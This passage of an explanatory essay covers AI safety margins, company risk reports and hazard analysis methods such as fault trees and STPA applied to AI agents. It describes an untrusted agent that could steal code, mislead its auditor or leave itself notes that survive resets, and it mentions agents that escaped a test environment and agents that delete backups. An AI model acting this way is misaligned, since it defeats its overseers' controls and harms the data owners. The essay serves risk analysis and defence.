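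Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using probabilities mainly to help set capability thresholds, and relying on those thresholds in release decisions. In the example, the limit without a margin would allow a model to raise a group's chance of success by 5 percentage points. A margin of 6.7 would lower that limit to about 0.75 points, so the stricter tier should begin there. The company still needs a test that can detect such a small effect, but it has a reason for where the tier begins, and critics can dispute each step.

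### Safeguards applied as a precaution

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections than it had used for any earlier model. These protections are meant to withstand persistent attempts at misuse and to stop most attackers from stealing the model's weights. They are required for models that can significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic applied them because it could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 had this ability, though it had not established that it did.

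OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks. It treated the system as having High capability in biology and chemistry and switched on the corresponding safeguards, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

Both companies used a margin of one tier, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants lighter safeguards. This policy makes sense when a false alarm does much less harm than a missed danger. If the model is harmless, the company has spent money on unnecessary security and blocked some biologists' legitimate questions.

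A precaution of this kind allows for errors in the assessment and some of the progress that users make after release. But "cannot rule out" could mean that the danger has a probability of 5% or 50%. A model with a 50% chance of having the dangerous ability, behind safeguards that stop 90% of attacks, carries the same expected harm as an unprotected model with a 5% chance. If a company reports only that it has acted cautiously, the public cannot tell whether the remaining risk is large or small.

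The precaution of treating a model as more dangerous than tests have shown also depends on working safeguards, which can fail unnoticed. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that screen for dangerous requests and answers. According to ai.rud.is, the company had not noticed the gap earlier, so it raised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though only to "low".

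A company can also run out of tiers to move up to. When Anthropic applied ASL-3, it had not yet defined the safeguards for the next level. OpenAI's level above High is Critical, at which it has promised to halt development until it has suitable safeguards. Moving up a tier in 2025 meant adding filters and security, but the next step up could mean stopping work on a model that may turn out to be harmless. Companies will then be under much more pressure to wait for definite evidence before moving up.

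### Safety that comes from limited ability

A model may also cause harm through misalignment, meaning it pursues aims its developers did not intend. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk that the company's models would contribute to a catastrophe in this way as "very low, but not fully negligible". In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment to "low".

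In its August argument, Anthropic first claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harmful things without anyone noticing. It also claims that its checks are unlikely to have missed severe misalignment, and that its safeguards would probably prevent many of the possible catastrophes.

In October 2026, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led them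 to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions in response to its comments.

Limited ability is a good reason to consider a model safe, because a model that cannot carry out a plan is harmless whatever its aims. Testers can also measure ability more easily than intentions. But this protection weakens as models improve. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model is seriously misaligned, a 1% chance that such a model could cause a catastrophe if nothing stopped it, and a 20% chance that the safeguards would fail. The risk is 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.2, or 1 in 10,000. If a later model has a 50% chance of being able to cause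 a catastrophe, the risk is 50 times higher, even though its alignment and safeguards are no worse. If the more capable model can also defeat the safeguards half the time, the risk is 1 in 80, which is 125 times the original.

In engineering terms, the load is growing while the capacity stays the same or falls. Anthropic's August report covered its models as of 15 July, and the METR review appeared 97 days later. At the assumed growth rate of 12.6-fold a year, the newest models would have had about twice as much effective compute by then. A finding that rests on a model's limited ability should therefore have an expiry date or specify a test result that would end its validity.

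The European code already requires developers to forecast when their models will exceed the highest tier that any of them has reached, and to report the foreseeable conditions under which their justification would fail. If the justification rests on a model's limited ability, one such condition could be that the model succeeds at a specified task that requires it to act covertly. The developer would then need evidence that its safeguards or alignment training are good enough by themselves, which METR's reviewers did not find in 2026.

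### Dangers that nobody has listed

Collman, Rogero and Brewer object to the whole approach in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that does not necessarily reflect the institute's views. They reviewed five frameworks, the latest from March 2025, and concluded that companies guard against dangers they have identified but never estimate the total risk. In the notation used earlier for structures, companies try to reduce *p*, the probability of the failures they know about, and write as if *q*, the probability of all other failures, were zero.

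Collman and colleagues cite as an example Anthropic's promise to make a compelling case that no danger it had left untested posed a substantial risk. Anthropic left highly persuasive AI out of the same policy because it did not yet understand it well enough. Collman and colleagues reply that companies should give a wide estimate for a poorly understood danger rather than omit it. They also argue that a test can only establish a minimum for what a model can do, whereas the frameworks treat the result as a maximum. They want companies to publish probabilities for known and unknown dangers, before and after safeguards, even if the figures are guesses.

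Companies have given reasons for leaving out some dangers. Cohere excluded self-replication, among others, saying that studies of its likelihood and how it would lead to harm were immature. Google DeepMind called its thresholds for misalignment exploratory and attached no criteria for acceptable risk to them. A precise figure for something nobody understands could also mislead people, and Koessler and colleagues warn that numbers can make a convenient conclusion look more plausible. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic partly answers the criticism by arguing explicitly that it has considered enough threats and by listing ways its assessment could be wrong.

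Collman and colleagues believe that disaster is the most likely result if anyone builds superhuman AI with today's understanding, and they expect honest estimates to show that companies should stop. A reader who doubts this can still accept their case for numerical estimates. Measure 4.1 mentions the accuracy of similar past assessments as something a safety margin should reflect, and nobody can calculate that accuracy from ratings such as "very low" and "low". A probability of catastrophe is almost as hard to check, because the event is meant never to happen. But a company can forecast smaller events, such as how often outsiders will get past its filters in the next six months. Comparing those forecasts with the results would show how far off its estimates tend to be, and so how large its margin needs to be.

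## Structured hazard analysis and its use on AI

Engineers can size a margin for a particular danger only after someone has noticed it. Structured hazard analysis makes noticing dangers less a matter of luck. Three of the best-known methods, failure modes and effects analysis, fault trees and System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), have different starting points and tend to reveal different dangers in the same system.

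Suppose a company lets an AI agent maintain its servers. The agent installs updates, frees disk space and backs up the customer database every night. Its account has permission to delete files, including the backups. The company most fears losing its customers' data permanently.

### From a failed part to its consequences

The US military published a procedure for failure modes and effects analysis in 1949. Analysts list the parts of a system and write down how each could fail, what the failure would cause and how someone could detect it. Many teams also rate each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and multiply the three ratings to rank the failures. The ratings below are invented.

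| Part | Failure | Effect | Severity × frequency × difficulty of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disk | Wears out | Service stops until staff restore a backup | 5 × 4 × 1 = 20 |
| Backup program | Writes unreadable files | Staff cannot restore data after another failure | 7 × 3 × 8 = 168 |
| Agent | Deletes the live database | Service stops until staff restore a backup | 5 × 3 × 1 = 15 |
| Agent | Deletes the backups | Staff cannot restore data after another failure | 7 × 2 × 5 = 70 |

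By this ranking, the company should first test whether its backups can be read, which is sensible. But the multiplied scores don't measure amounts of risk, because a severity of 10 isn't necessarily twice as bad as a severity of 5. The table also lists failures one at a time, so it has no row for permanent data loss, which happens only if the live database and the backups are both lost.

### From the accident back to its causes

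Fault trees deal with combinations. Engineers at Bell Laboratories devised them in the early 1960s to study the launch controls of the Minuteman missile. An analyst starts from the accident and works backwards to the events that could produce it. An AND gate joins events that must all happen, and an OR gate joins events of which one is enough. For two events A and B,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given A)

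P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

If the events are independent, the first rule becomes P(A) × P(B), and the second becomes 1 − (1 − P(A))(1 − P(B)).

In the server example, permanent loss requires that the live database is gone AND that no backup works. Assume the following, again with invented numbers:

- A disk fault destroys the live database in 2% of years.
- The agent deletes the live database by mistake in 1% of years.
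- The backup is unreadable 2% of the time.
- When the agent deletes the live database, it deletes the backup too in 30% of cases, perhaps because it has taken the whole system for an abandoned test copy.

An analyst who overlooks the link between the two deletions would treat the backup's deletion as a separate event with a probability of 0.3%. The chance of losing the live database is 1 − 0.98 × 0.99, or 2.98%, and the chance of having no working backup is 1 − 0.98 × 0.997, or 2.29%. Multiplying the two gives a chance of about 7 in 10,000 a year of both happening.

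With the link included, a disk fault combined with an unreadable backup contributes 2% × 2%, or 4 in 10,000. A mistaken deletion leaves no working backup in 31.4% of cases (1 − 0.7 × 0.98), which adds 31.4 in 10,000. The total is about 35 in 10,000, five times the first answer.

The company could respond by keeping more copies, which is a numerical margin, or by changing what the agent is able to do.

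| Change | Permanent losses per 10,000 years |
|---|---|
| None | 35 |
| Three backups instead of one, all within the agent's reach | 30 |
| One backup, which the agent cannot delete | 6 |
| Three backups, which the agent cannot delete | 0.002 |

Extra copies protect very well against unreadable files. If their faults are independent, all three copies fail together only 8 times in a million. But the agent can delete three copies as easily as one, so the extra copies hardly change the total risk of loss until the company removes the agent's permission to delete them.

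The last figure in the table is not credible. If a single bug in the backup program ruins all three copies once in 1,000 times, the result rises from 0.002 to 0.3, more than a hundredfold.

A fault tree is also useful without numbers. Analysts can use it to list the minimal cut sets, which are the smallest sets of events that are enough to cause the accident. The set "disk fault and unreadable backup" has two events, but "agent mistakes the whole system for a test copy" has only one, so the company has no second barrier against that mistake.

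### The Reactor Safety Study and Three Mile Island

Nuclear power provides the best evidence that such an analysis can find hazards a margin does not cover. In the early 1970s, American regulators required reactors to survive a sudden break in the largest cooling pipe, and designers sized the emergency cooling for that accident. In 1975 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The study combined fault trees with event trees, which start from a fault such as a leak and branch according to which safety systems work.

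The study found that small leaks, routine disturbances and human error contributed more to the risk of the core melting than large pipe breaks did. It estimated that leaks through holes of half an inch to two inches were about ten times as frequent as large breaks. After a small leak, the pressure in the reactor stays high, so the low-pressure pumps that would flood the reactor after a large break cannot force water in until the pressure falls, however much capacity they have.

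The study estimated the probability of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainties, partly because of sparse data and poor statistical treatment. The group could not tell whether the probability was too high or too low. It nevertheless endorsed the method and complained that regulators and researchers were still paying too little attention to small leaks, disturbances and human error. In January 1979 the Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary.

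Two months later, on 28 March, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania opened after a routine disturbance and stuck open, which amounted to a small leak. A light on the control panel went out when the valve received the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean the valve had closed. Other instruments also misled them, and they believed the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted, though little radioactivity escaped.

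The accident at Three Mile Island supports the study's ranking of dangers much better than it supports the estimated probability of a core melt. American commercial reactors had by then run for roughly 450 reactor-years in total. At 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of a core melt in that time was only about 2%. One accident cannot prove the estimate wrong, but it fits the review group's doubts. Rasmussen's team also had not predicted this particular accident. It had analysed two reactors, neither of the make used at Three Mile Island.

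### Commands that are unsafe although nothing has broken

The light on the control panel worked as designed, but it showed the command sent to the valve rather than the valve's position. Nancy Leveson of MIT developed STPA for accidents of this kind, in which parts that work as designed interact badly. She treats safety as a control problem, in which a person or automated system gives commands, receives feedback and relies on a picture of the situation that may be wrong.

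Analysts first identify the losses that the people affected want to avoid. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, define a loss broadly, as the violation of anything a stakeholder values. In the server example, it is the permanent loss of customer data. The analysts then identify the hazards, which are system states that would lead to a loss under bad enough conditions. Here the hazard is that no restorable copy of the data exists outside the live database. Negating the hazard gives the constraint that at least one such copy must exist at all times.

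Next, the analysts draw the control structure. Managers set the agent's permissions, an engineer gives it tasks and can stop it, and the agent sends commands to the storage system. Feedback travels the other way, as messages about free space and finished backups. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) lists four ways a command can be unsafe, and the analysts consider all four for each command. The table applies them to the agent's command to delete a backup.

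| Way of being unsafe | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The agent does not give the command | Old backups fill the disk, so tonight's backup fails | A margin of free disk space |
| The agent gives it when it should not | It deletes the only backup that works | A design change: the agent loses the permission |
| The agent gives it at the wrong time | It deletes last week's backup before anyone has checked the new one | A design change: the storage system refuses until a test restore succeeds |
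| The command lasts too long | A clean-up job runs on past the old files into current ones | A time margin: deleted files stay recoverable for a while |

The last step is to work out why each unsafe command might occur. The agent might delete last week's backup too early because it has received the message "backup complete". The backup program sends that message when it finishes writing, but the agent takes it to mean that the file can be restored. The operators made the same mistake about the valve. A more careful agent would make it too, because the agent acts correctly on the information it has. The company has to change the feedback, for example by reporting the result of a test restore.

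STPA can identify which quantity needs a margin, but not how large the margin should be. For the runaway clean-up job, that quantity is the time people need to notice and respond. If an alert takes 30 minutes to appear, the engineer on call takes up to two hours to respond, and the investigation takes another hour, deleted files must stay recoverable for at least three and a half hours. Keeping them recoverable for 24 hours gives a safety factor of almost seven, but that is too short for a holiday weekend when nobody is on call. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) identifies errors of timing and duration as especially hard to handle in AI, because an AI system can act much faster than the people who control it.

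### Findings about AI companies' own controls

Mylius applied STPA to a published scenario in which an AI company uses an agent it does not fully trust for research on its own code. A weaker model that the company does trust, a second copy of the agent and a human auditor all check the agent's work. The analysis started from 18 hazards and followed one of them, the agent sending secret code to outsiders, through four unsafe commands to their possible causes:

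- Staff detect an attempted theft but delay the shutdown, because an important project is running and the security team lacks the authority to insist.
- A bug leaves part of the agent's memory intact after a reset, and nothing checks that the reset worked.
- The agent persuades the auditor that a suspicious piece of work is harmless.
- The agent leaves itself notes in ordinary files, which survive the resets.

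The first two causes lie in the company's organisation and software, so a test of the model's ability to steal code would not reveal them, and a larger buffer on the test score would not remove them. The exercise is only modest evidence for STPA, however, because the original scenario was a sketch that was not presented as complete, no real company was involved, and Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same causes.

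In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) studied a similar case, a coding agent inside a typical leading AI company, which they reconstructed from public documents. They set aside fault trees and failure modes and effects analysis because both are methods for finding parts that fail, whereas people may lose control of an AI system gradually, without any single failure. Using STPA, they found that a command to stop the agent could come too late, either because the company's procedure for deciding is slow or because the warning sits in a queue.

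Carlucci and colleagues also read AI companies' published safety policies as if they were design documents and looked for missing pieces. They found nobody named as responsible for several tasks, including assessing catastrophic risk and deciding whether to pause or restrict an agent. The policies named someone with authority to widen an agent's deployment, but nobody with authority to narrow it. The researchers point out that the companies may have assigned these tasks internally, but outsiders cannot check.

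They also used the Functional Resonance Analysis Method to examine how ordinary variation in people's work can add up to an accident. The same managers and safety staff set the agent's permissions, the rules for reviewing code and the thresholds for alerts. Under pressure to work faster, they may relax all of these a little at a time. If four independent checks each miss 10% of dangerous changes, 1 in 10,000 gets past them all. If the same pressure raises each miss rate to 30%, 81 in 10,000 get through. Someone who examined any one check would find it still working, with a miss rate only three times as high.

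Carlucci and colleagues did not confirm that such drift is happening anywhere, because that would require records that only the companies have. They suggest that auditors collect figures such as the time from alert to intervention, the number of exceptions to the agent's restrictions, and the amount of code the agent produces per human reviewer. A company could then set limits on these figures and see whether its safety margin is shrinking.

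### Putting probabilities on harm from AI

Other researchers have tried to carry the whole of the nuclear method over to AI, including the probabilities. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a study led by the research organisation SaferAI, built models of nine kinds of cyberattack, from simple phishing to espionage by states. Each model multiplies four factors:

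expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The model estimates an attack's chance of success from its steps, such as getting into a network and moving through it. The attacker must succeed at every step, so the model combines the steps with an AND gate. When several techniques could accomplish a step, the model uses an OR gate if the attacker can try them all, and a separate rule if the attacker has to pick one.

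The researchers first estimated each factor for a world without useful AI, using past incidents and expert review. They then estimated how the factors change as AI models solve harder tasks on two hacking benchmarks. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated these changes for one of the attacks, in two rounds with a discussion in between. The researchers also used language models playing the part of experts to produce estimates for all nine attacks. They combined the estimates and their uncertainties in a simulation.

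In seven of the nine models, the AI systems of the time raised the expected damage. All four factors contributed, and neither weak nor strong attackers consistently gained more. A threshold on a single capability cannot provide this information, because moderate gains compound. If an attack has five steps and AI raises the chance of success at each from 70% to 80%, the chance of completing all five almost doubles, from 17% to 33%. If AI also brings in 20% more attackers, who each try 20% more often, the expected damage rises 2.8-fold.

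The numerical estimates are weak. The experts disagreed much more about quantities such as the number of attackers than about the chances of success, and their estimates varied more for harder benchmark tasks. The simulated experts gave lower totals and were more certain of them, which is worrying in a method meant to expose uncertainty. Neither benchmark measures skill at deceiving people, although several of the attacks depend on it. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions yet, and published them so that experts could identify their specific disagreements.

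Cybercrime has a long record of incidents, but Carlucci and colleagues judged that the same approach fails for loss of control over an AI system, because there is no agreed list of the steps and no catastrophe of this kind has ever happened. They gave no likelihoods because they thought figures derived from public documents would create a false impression of precision.

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, propose rough bands instead of exact probabilities. Their workbook takes assessors through a model's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, its access to tools and the parts of society it could harm. For each scenario the assessors choose one of six levels of severity and one of nine levels of likelihood, most of them a factor of ten wide, and record their reasons. They can split a scenario into steps:

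P(harm) = P(the model has the ability) × P(someone misuses it, given the ability) × P(harm, given the misuse)

Bands show how uncertain the estimates are, but errors in the separate steps still multiply. The workbook's summary also reports the highest risk level among the scenarios instead of adding their risks together. Ten independent scenarios that each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing the same harm have a combined chance of almost 1 in 100, yet the summary would show the level for 1 in 1,000. A careful reader could notice this from a separate table that counts the scenarios at each level. Wisakanto and colleagues report favourable comments from risk experts who reviewed the framework, but no results from assessing a real AI system.

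### From a list of hazards to a safety case

A hazard analysis lists dangers and remedies, but someone still has to judge whether the whole system is safe enough. In several industries, the developer has to argue in writing that it is. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety case as a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its four parts are the scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. The burden of proof is on the developer, because the system counts as unsafe until the argument is convincing.

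A margin can be part of such an argument. In a sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the developer argues that a model lacks the ability to cause a catastrophe. The argument includes a buffer for a year of expected improvements in prompting and scaffolding, and for some further training. Once improvements exceed the buffer, the argument no longer holds and the developer must write a new one. Because the buffer is tied to a stated claim about how the model might become dangerous, a critic can dispute both its size and its purpose.

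In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that AI researchers have borrowed the safety case without the practices that make it work. Most of the AI safety cases they reviewed are made once a model is finished, on the grounds that tests have found nothing dangerous enough to prevent release. In aviation or nuclear power, engineers begin the safety case before they build the system and maintain it until the system is retired. They identify hazards, remove those they can, reduce the rest and record who accepts the remaining risk. The argument that an aircraft is safe to fly therefore rests on decisions made throughout its design as well as on test results.

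To show what they want, Feakins and colleagues outline an argument about two dangers, help with weapons of mass destruction and a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims. For each, they ask for evidence from training, release and later monitoring. For weapons, a developer might remove dangerous material from the training data, train the model to refuse, and then add filters. The outline shows how to organise the evidence, but not that the approach finds new hazards, because AI companies were already watching for both of these.

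Researchers have little direct evidence that safety cases reduce accidents, as Buhl and colleagues acknowledge, though most practitioners consider them effective. Critics warn that safety cases can give false assurance, and the loss of a British Nimrod patrol aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006 supports this warning. Fuel that had probably leaked during mid-air refuelling caught fire near a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, completed the year before, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway and had left about 40% of the hazards open. Feakins and colleagues call this "paper safety" and regard systematic hazard analysis as the remedy, although the Nimrod team also had a list of hazards and did not take it seriously.

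### Missing hazards, different analysts and guessed numbers

No method can prove that a list of hazards is complete. STPA's four questions cover the ways a listed command can be unsafe, but they do not cover a command that is missing from the diagram. If a contractor's software can also delete the server company's backups and nobody has included that command in the diagram, the analysis will not find the danger.

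Mylius replies that an unsystematic search has the same gaps and makes them harder to see. A diagram at least shows which commands the analysts considered. Analysts can also find a weak point without knowing exactly how it will fail. For example, OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment through a then-unknown flaw in its only link to the outside. Nobody could have listed that flaw before the Hugging Face breach, but an analyst could have asked what would happen if the link failed and recommended a second barrier, though this is easier to see in hindsight.

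Carlucci and colleagues expect that different analysts would draw different control structures from the same documents and find different hazards, but they argue that the methods record these judgments so that others can examine them. They also used language models to suggest possible causes, and warn that this may have skewed what they considered. Having two teams work separately and compare their lists would provide some check, though both may overlook the same things if they rely on the same language model.

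Guessed probabilities are a more serious problem for fault trees than for STPA, which does not need them. But a guess can be good enough to choose between remedies. In the server example, the 30% figure for how often the agent deletes the backup along with the live database is invented. Three backups within the agent's reach leave a risk of 100 in 10,000 multiplied by that figure, and one backup out of its reach leaves a risk of 6 in 10,000. The protected backup is therefore better only if the figure is above 6%, so the company does not need to know whether the true value is 20% or 50%. If it thinks the value might be close to 6%, it can find out more or adopt both remedies.

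Hazard analysis takes skilled people's time, and AI companies release models quickly. Mylius cites a trial at Google in which two engineers applied STPA part-time for five months to the reliability of an online service. They found defects, and Google says that finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The effort was small for such a result, but the service was not an AI model, and the estimate was made in hindsight.

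### Models that nobody fully understands

Engineers can trace a cable's failure down to a crack growing in a single wire, but the analysis of an AI model stops much earlier. The fault tree for the server company contains the event "agent deletes the live database by mistake", and nobody can break it down into failures of smaller parts with known rates. Wisakanto and colleagues name this as a main obstacle to using the nuclear method on AI, along with the possibility that a model will find new ways around its safeguards. A model that adapts to the checks on it also makes their failures depend on one another, so multiplying their miss rates underestimates the chance that all of them miss.

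Interpretability research, which studies the activity inside a neural network to explain its behaviour, could in principle identify the missing causes. Feakins and colleagues mention a proposal to use its findings as evidence in safety cases. But in 2025 Wisakanto and colleagues judged that neural networks remained hard to break down into working parts, despite researchers' best efforts. Anthropic has nevertheless used interpretability tools to look for signs of problems in its models before releasing them.

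For now, interpretability is more useful for providing warnings than for identifying causes to include in a fault tree. If a monitor stopped 80% of the agent's mistaken deletions before they took effect, the server company's risk would fall from 35 to about 10 in 10,000 a year. But nobody can yet justify a figure like 80% for a new model, because the monitor may miss the kinds of mistake that its makers have not seen.

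Defenders of STPA reply that much of the danger lies outside the model, where people can understand it, which is why Mylius applies the method to the surrounding system. An analyst can assume that the agent might, for any reason, give any command its account has permission to run, and ask what would prevent the loss. Putting the backup out of the agent's reach lowers the risk to 6 in 10,000, a larger reduction than the monitor provides, and doesn't require knowing how the agent works.

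That reply is weaker when the dangerous ability is also the useful one. The server company can remove an agent's permission to delete backups without making it much less useful, but it cannot forbid a coding agent to write code, so it has to rely on people or programs to tell harmful code from harmless code. A better understanding of what happens inside the model would help much more here than in the backup case.

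## Choosing between a uniform margin and further analysis

A uniform margin imposes delay, extra safeguards or lost performance on every developer, whether or not its model is dangerous. Analysis costs money for every model, but it can spare the developers of harmless models these burdens. Whether it is worth the money depends mainly on how many dangerous models the analysts miss.

### A worked comparison

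To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose developers release 100 models in a year and 5 of them are hazardous. Each hazardous model carries an expected loss of $200 million, so doing nothing costs $1 billion. A uniform margin costs $2 million per model, or $200 million for all 100, and prevents 90% of the harm. The remaining harm costs $100 million, which brings the total to $300 million.

Analysis costs $1 million per model. Each hazard that the analysts find costs another $10 million to fix, and the fix prevents all the harm. If the analysts miss a share *m* of the hazards, the total in millions of dollars is

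100 + 5(1 − *m*) × 10 + 5*m* × 200 = 150 + 950*m*

Analysis is cheaper than the margin if *m* is below 150/950, or about 16%.

| Case | Uniform margin ($ million) | Analysis ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts find all five hazards | 300 | 150 |
| Analysts miss one of the five | 300 | 340 |
| Analysts miss all five | 300 | 1,100 |
| Analysts miss one, and the margin acts on the wrong failure mechanism | 1,200 | 340 |

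In the last row, the margin prevents none of the harm, just as extra strength does not stop a bridge from fluttering. Developers pay $200 million for the margin and $1,000 million of harm still occurs, so the margin is worse than doing nothing.

A regulator seldom knows whether a margin acts on the right mechanism. If the probability that it does not is *w*, the margin's expected cost is 300 + 900*w* million dollars. When *w* is 10%, that is $390 million, and analysis is cheaper even if analysts miss up to 25% of the hazards. When *w* is 50%, they can miss up to 63%. A regulator who is unsure how models fail therefore has reason to distrust the margin, but analysts usually miss more hazards when they share that uncertainty.

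The case for analysis is stronger when hazards are rare, because a uniform margin then adds costs to more harmless models for each dangerous one. If 1 model in 100 is hazardous, analysis is cheaper as long as it misses less than 58% of hazards. If 20 in 100 are hazardous, it must miss less than 8% to be cheaper. Analysis can also be too expensive even if it finds every hazard, as it is at $3 million per model, when it costs $350 million.

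A regulator can test the miss rate by planting known flaws in models and asking analysts to find them. Analysts with a true miss rate of 16% would have less than a 5% chance of finding 18 out of 18 independent flaws, so a perfect score would be fairly good evidence that analysis is the cheaper choice. But testers can plant only flaws they have thought of, and the score is weak evidence of how well the analysts would find other flaws.

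### Simple rules and precise ones

Legal economists have studied a similar choice. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes laws by when their content is decided. Lawmakers set a rule, such as a speed limit of 50 mph, before anyone acts. With a standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, courts decide much of what the law requires afterwards, when they apply it. Rules usually cost more to write and standards cost more to apply, so a rule is the better choice when it will govern many similar cases.

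Kaplow treats a law's precision as a separate matter. A rule can be simple, with one speed limit for every road, or complex, with different limits for different roads, vehicles and weather. A uniform margin is a simple rule, a schedule of hazard-specific margins is a complex one, and assessing each model individually is closer to a standard. In *General Characteristics of Rules*, Kaplow (2012) compares such laws by the resources needed to formulate and apply them. Simple rules need fewer resources but misclassify more cases, restricting some harmless conduct and permitting some dangerous conduct.

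Suppose a regulator could spend $50 million once to work out which margin suits each kind of model, and then $300,000 per model to apply the result. For 100 models this would cost $80 million, compared with $100 million for analysing each model separately. The two approaches cost the same at about 71 models. If AI changes so much that the regulator has to repeat the research after 40 models, analysing each model separately is cheaper. Toxicologists can use data to replace a default factor for a whole group of chemicals because the chemicals do not change.

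In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want to restrict the compute that companies spend on making AI more capable, so they have to define which work counts. The simplest definition would count all of a company's work. It would be easy to apply and hard to evade, but it would also restrict safety research and the public's access to models, so Westover and Sheffield propose a more complex definition with exceptions for both. They would rather count harmless work by mistake than exempt real capabilities research, and they suggest dropping some exceptions if these prove hard to judge.

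### What a flat charge rewards

In the worked comparison, the margin costs $200 million, and the developers of the 95 harmless models pay $190 million of it. A developer who makes a hazardous model harmless still pays $2 million. Careful developers therefore pay for precautions that only careless ones need, and they gain nothing under the rule by being safer than it requires.

Flat-rate insurance has the same weakness. From the 1930s until 1993, American banks all paid the same rate on their deposits for federal insurance, however risky their lending. A bank that made riskier loans kept the extra profit if they succeeded, while the insurance fund bore much of the loss if they failed. The wave of bank failures in the 1980s persuaded Congress that a single rate was a mistake, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation Improvement Act of 1991 required risk-based premiums. Those failures had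 other causes, such as falling oil and property prices, so they do not show how much harm the flat rate did.

A fixed threshold also gives people a reason to stay just below it. French labour law long imposed extra duties on firms with 50 or more employees, and many more firms had 49 employees than 50. An AI developer planning a training run of 1.05 × 10^26 operations could avoid some of California's duties by cutting the run by 5%, with hardly any effect on the model's abilities or its danger.

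Nobody has shown that AI developers keep their models' training compute below regulatory thresholds to avoid regulation. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below California's threshold, but better algorithms could explain that. An unusually large number of models just under the threshold and very few just over it would suggest avoidance, but outsiders lack the compute figures to check.

A rule can instead limit the risk itself. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, proposes that independent assessors estimate the risk each company creates and that the government enforce a maximum. Its example of a maximum is a 1% chance per month of an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of control over the future. A rule that only fixes shares of compute does not reward a company for using a safer algorithm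 that is ten times less efficient, or for withdrawing a model it had caught misbehaving. Under a risk limit, either step could lower the company's measured risk.

The example also shows how a small monthly risk accumulates. If three companies each run a 1% risk of catastrophe every month for 18 months, the total chance is 1 − 0.99^54, or about 42%.

### When companies analyse their own models

A company has a reason to influence an analysis that determines how much it must spend. In the worked comparison, a developer who finds a hazard pays $10 million to fix it, while most of the $200 million loss from an unfixed hazard would fall on other people. A developer can save the $10 million by looking less hard. If one of the five does so and misses its hazard, the total cost rises from $150 million to $340 million, which is more than the uniform margin would have cost.

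Large enough penalties can correct this incentive. If auditors discover one concealed hazard in ten, the fine must exceed $100 million for concealment to cost a developer more, on average, than the fix. Auditors must also be able to distinguish hazards a developer concealed from those it overlooked.

A fixed rule needs less judgment. The AI Futures Project considers a risk limit the best regime in principle, but it expects companies to press assessors to find their models safe. It also worries that a government could use biased assessments to punish a company it dislikes. A limit on compute applies equally to every leading company, and violations are easier to prove. The group therefore recommends starting with simpler measures and moving to a risk limit as competent assessors become available.

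These are good reasons for a fixed rule even when honest analysis would be more accurate. The safety case for the Nimrod aircraft failed partly because the people who prepared it assumed that the aircraft was safe. A fixed rule prevents companies from arguing over their own cases, but the regulator can still choose a number that has little to do with the harm.

### A quarter of compute for safety

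*We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), a pseudonymous LessWrong post from November 2026, proposes that AI companies devote a quarter of their compute to safety by the time models reach 205 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index combines a model's results on many tests into one score.

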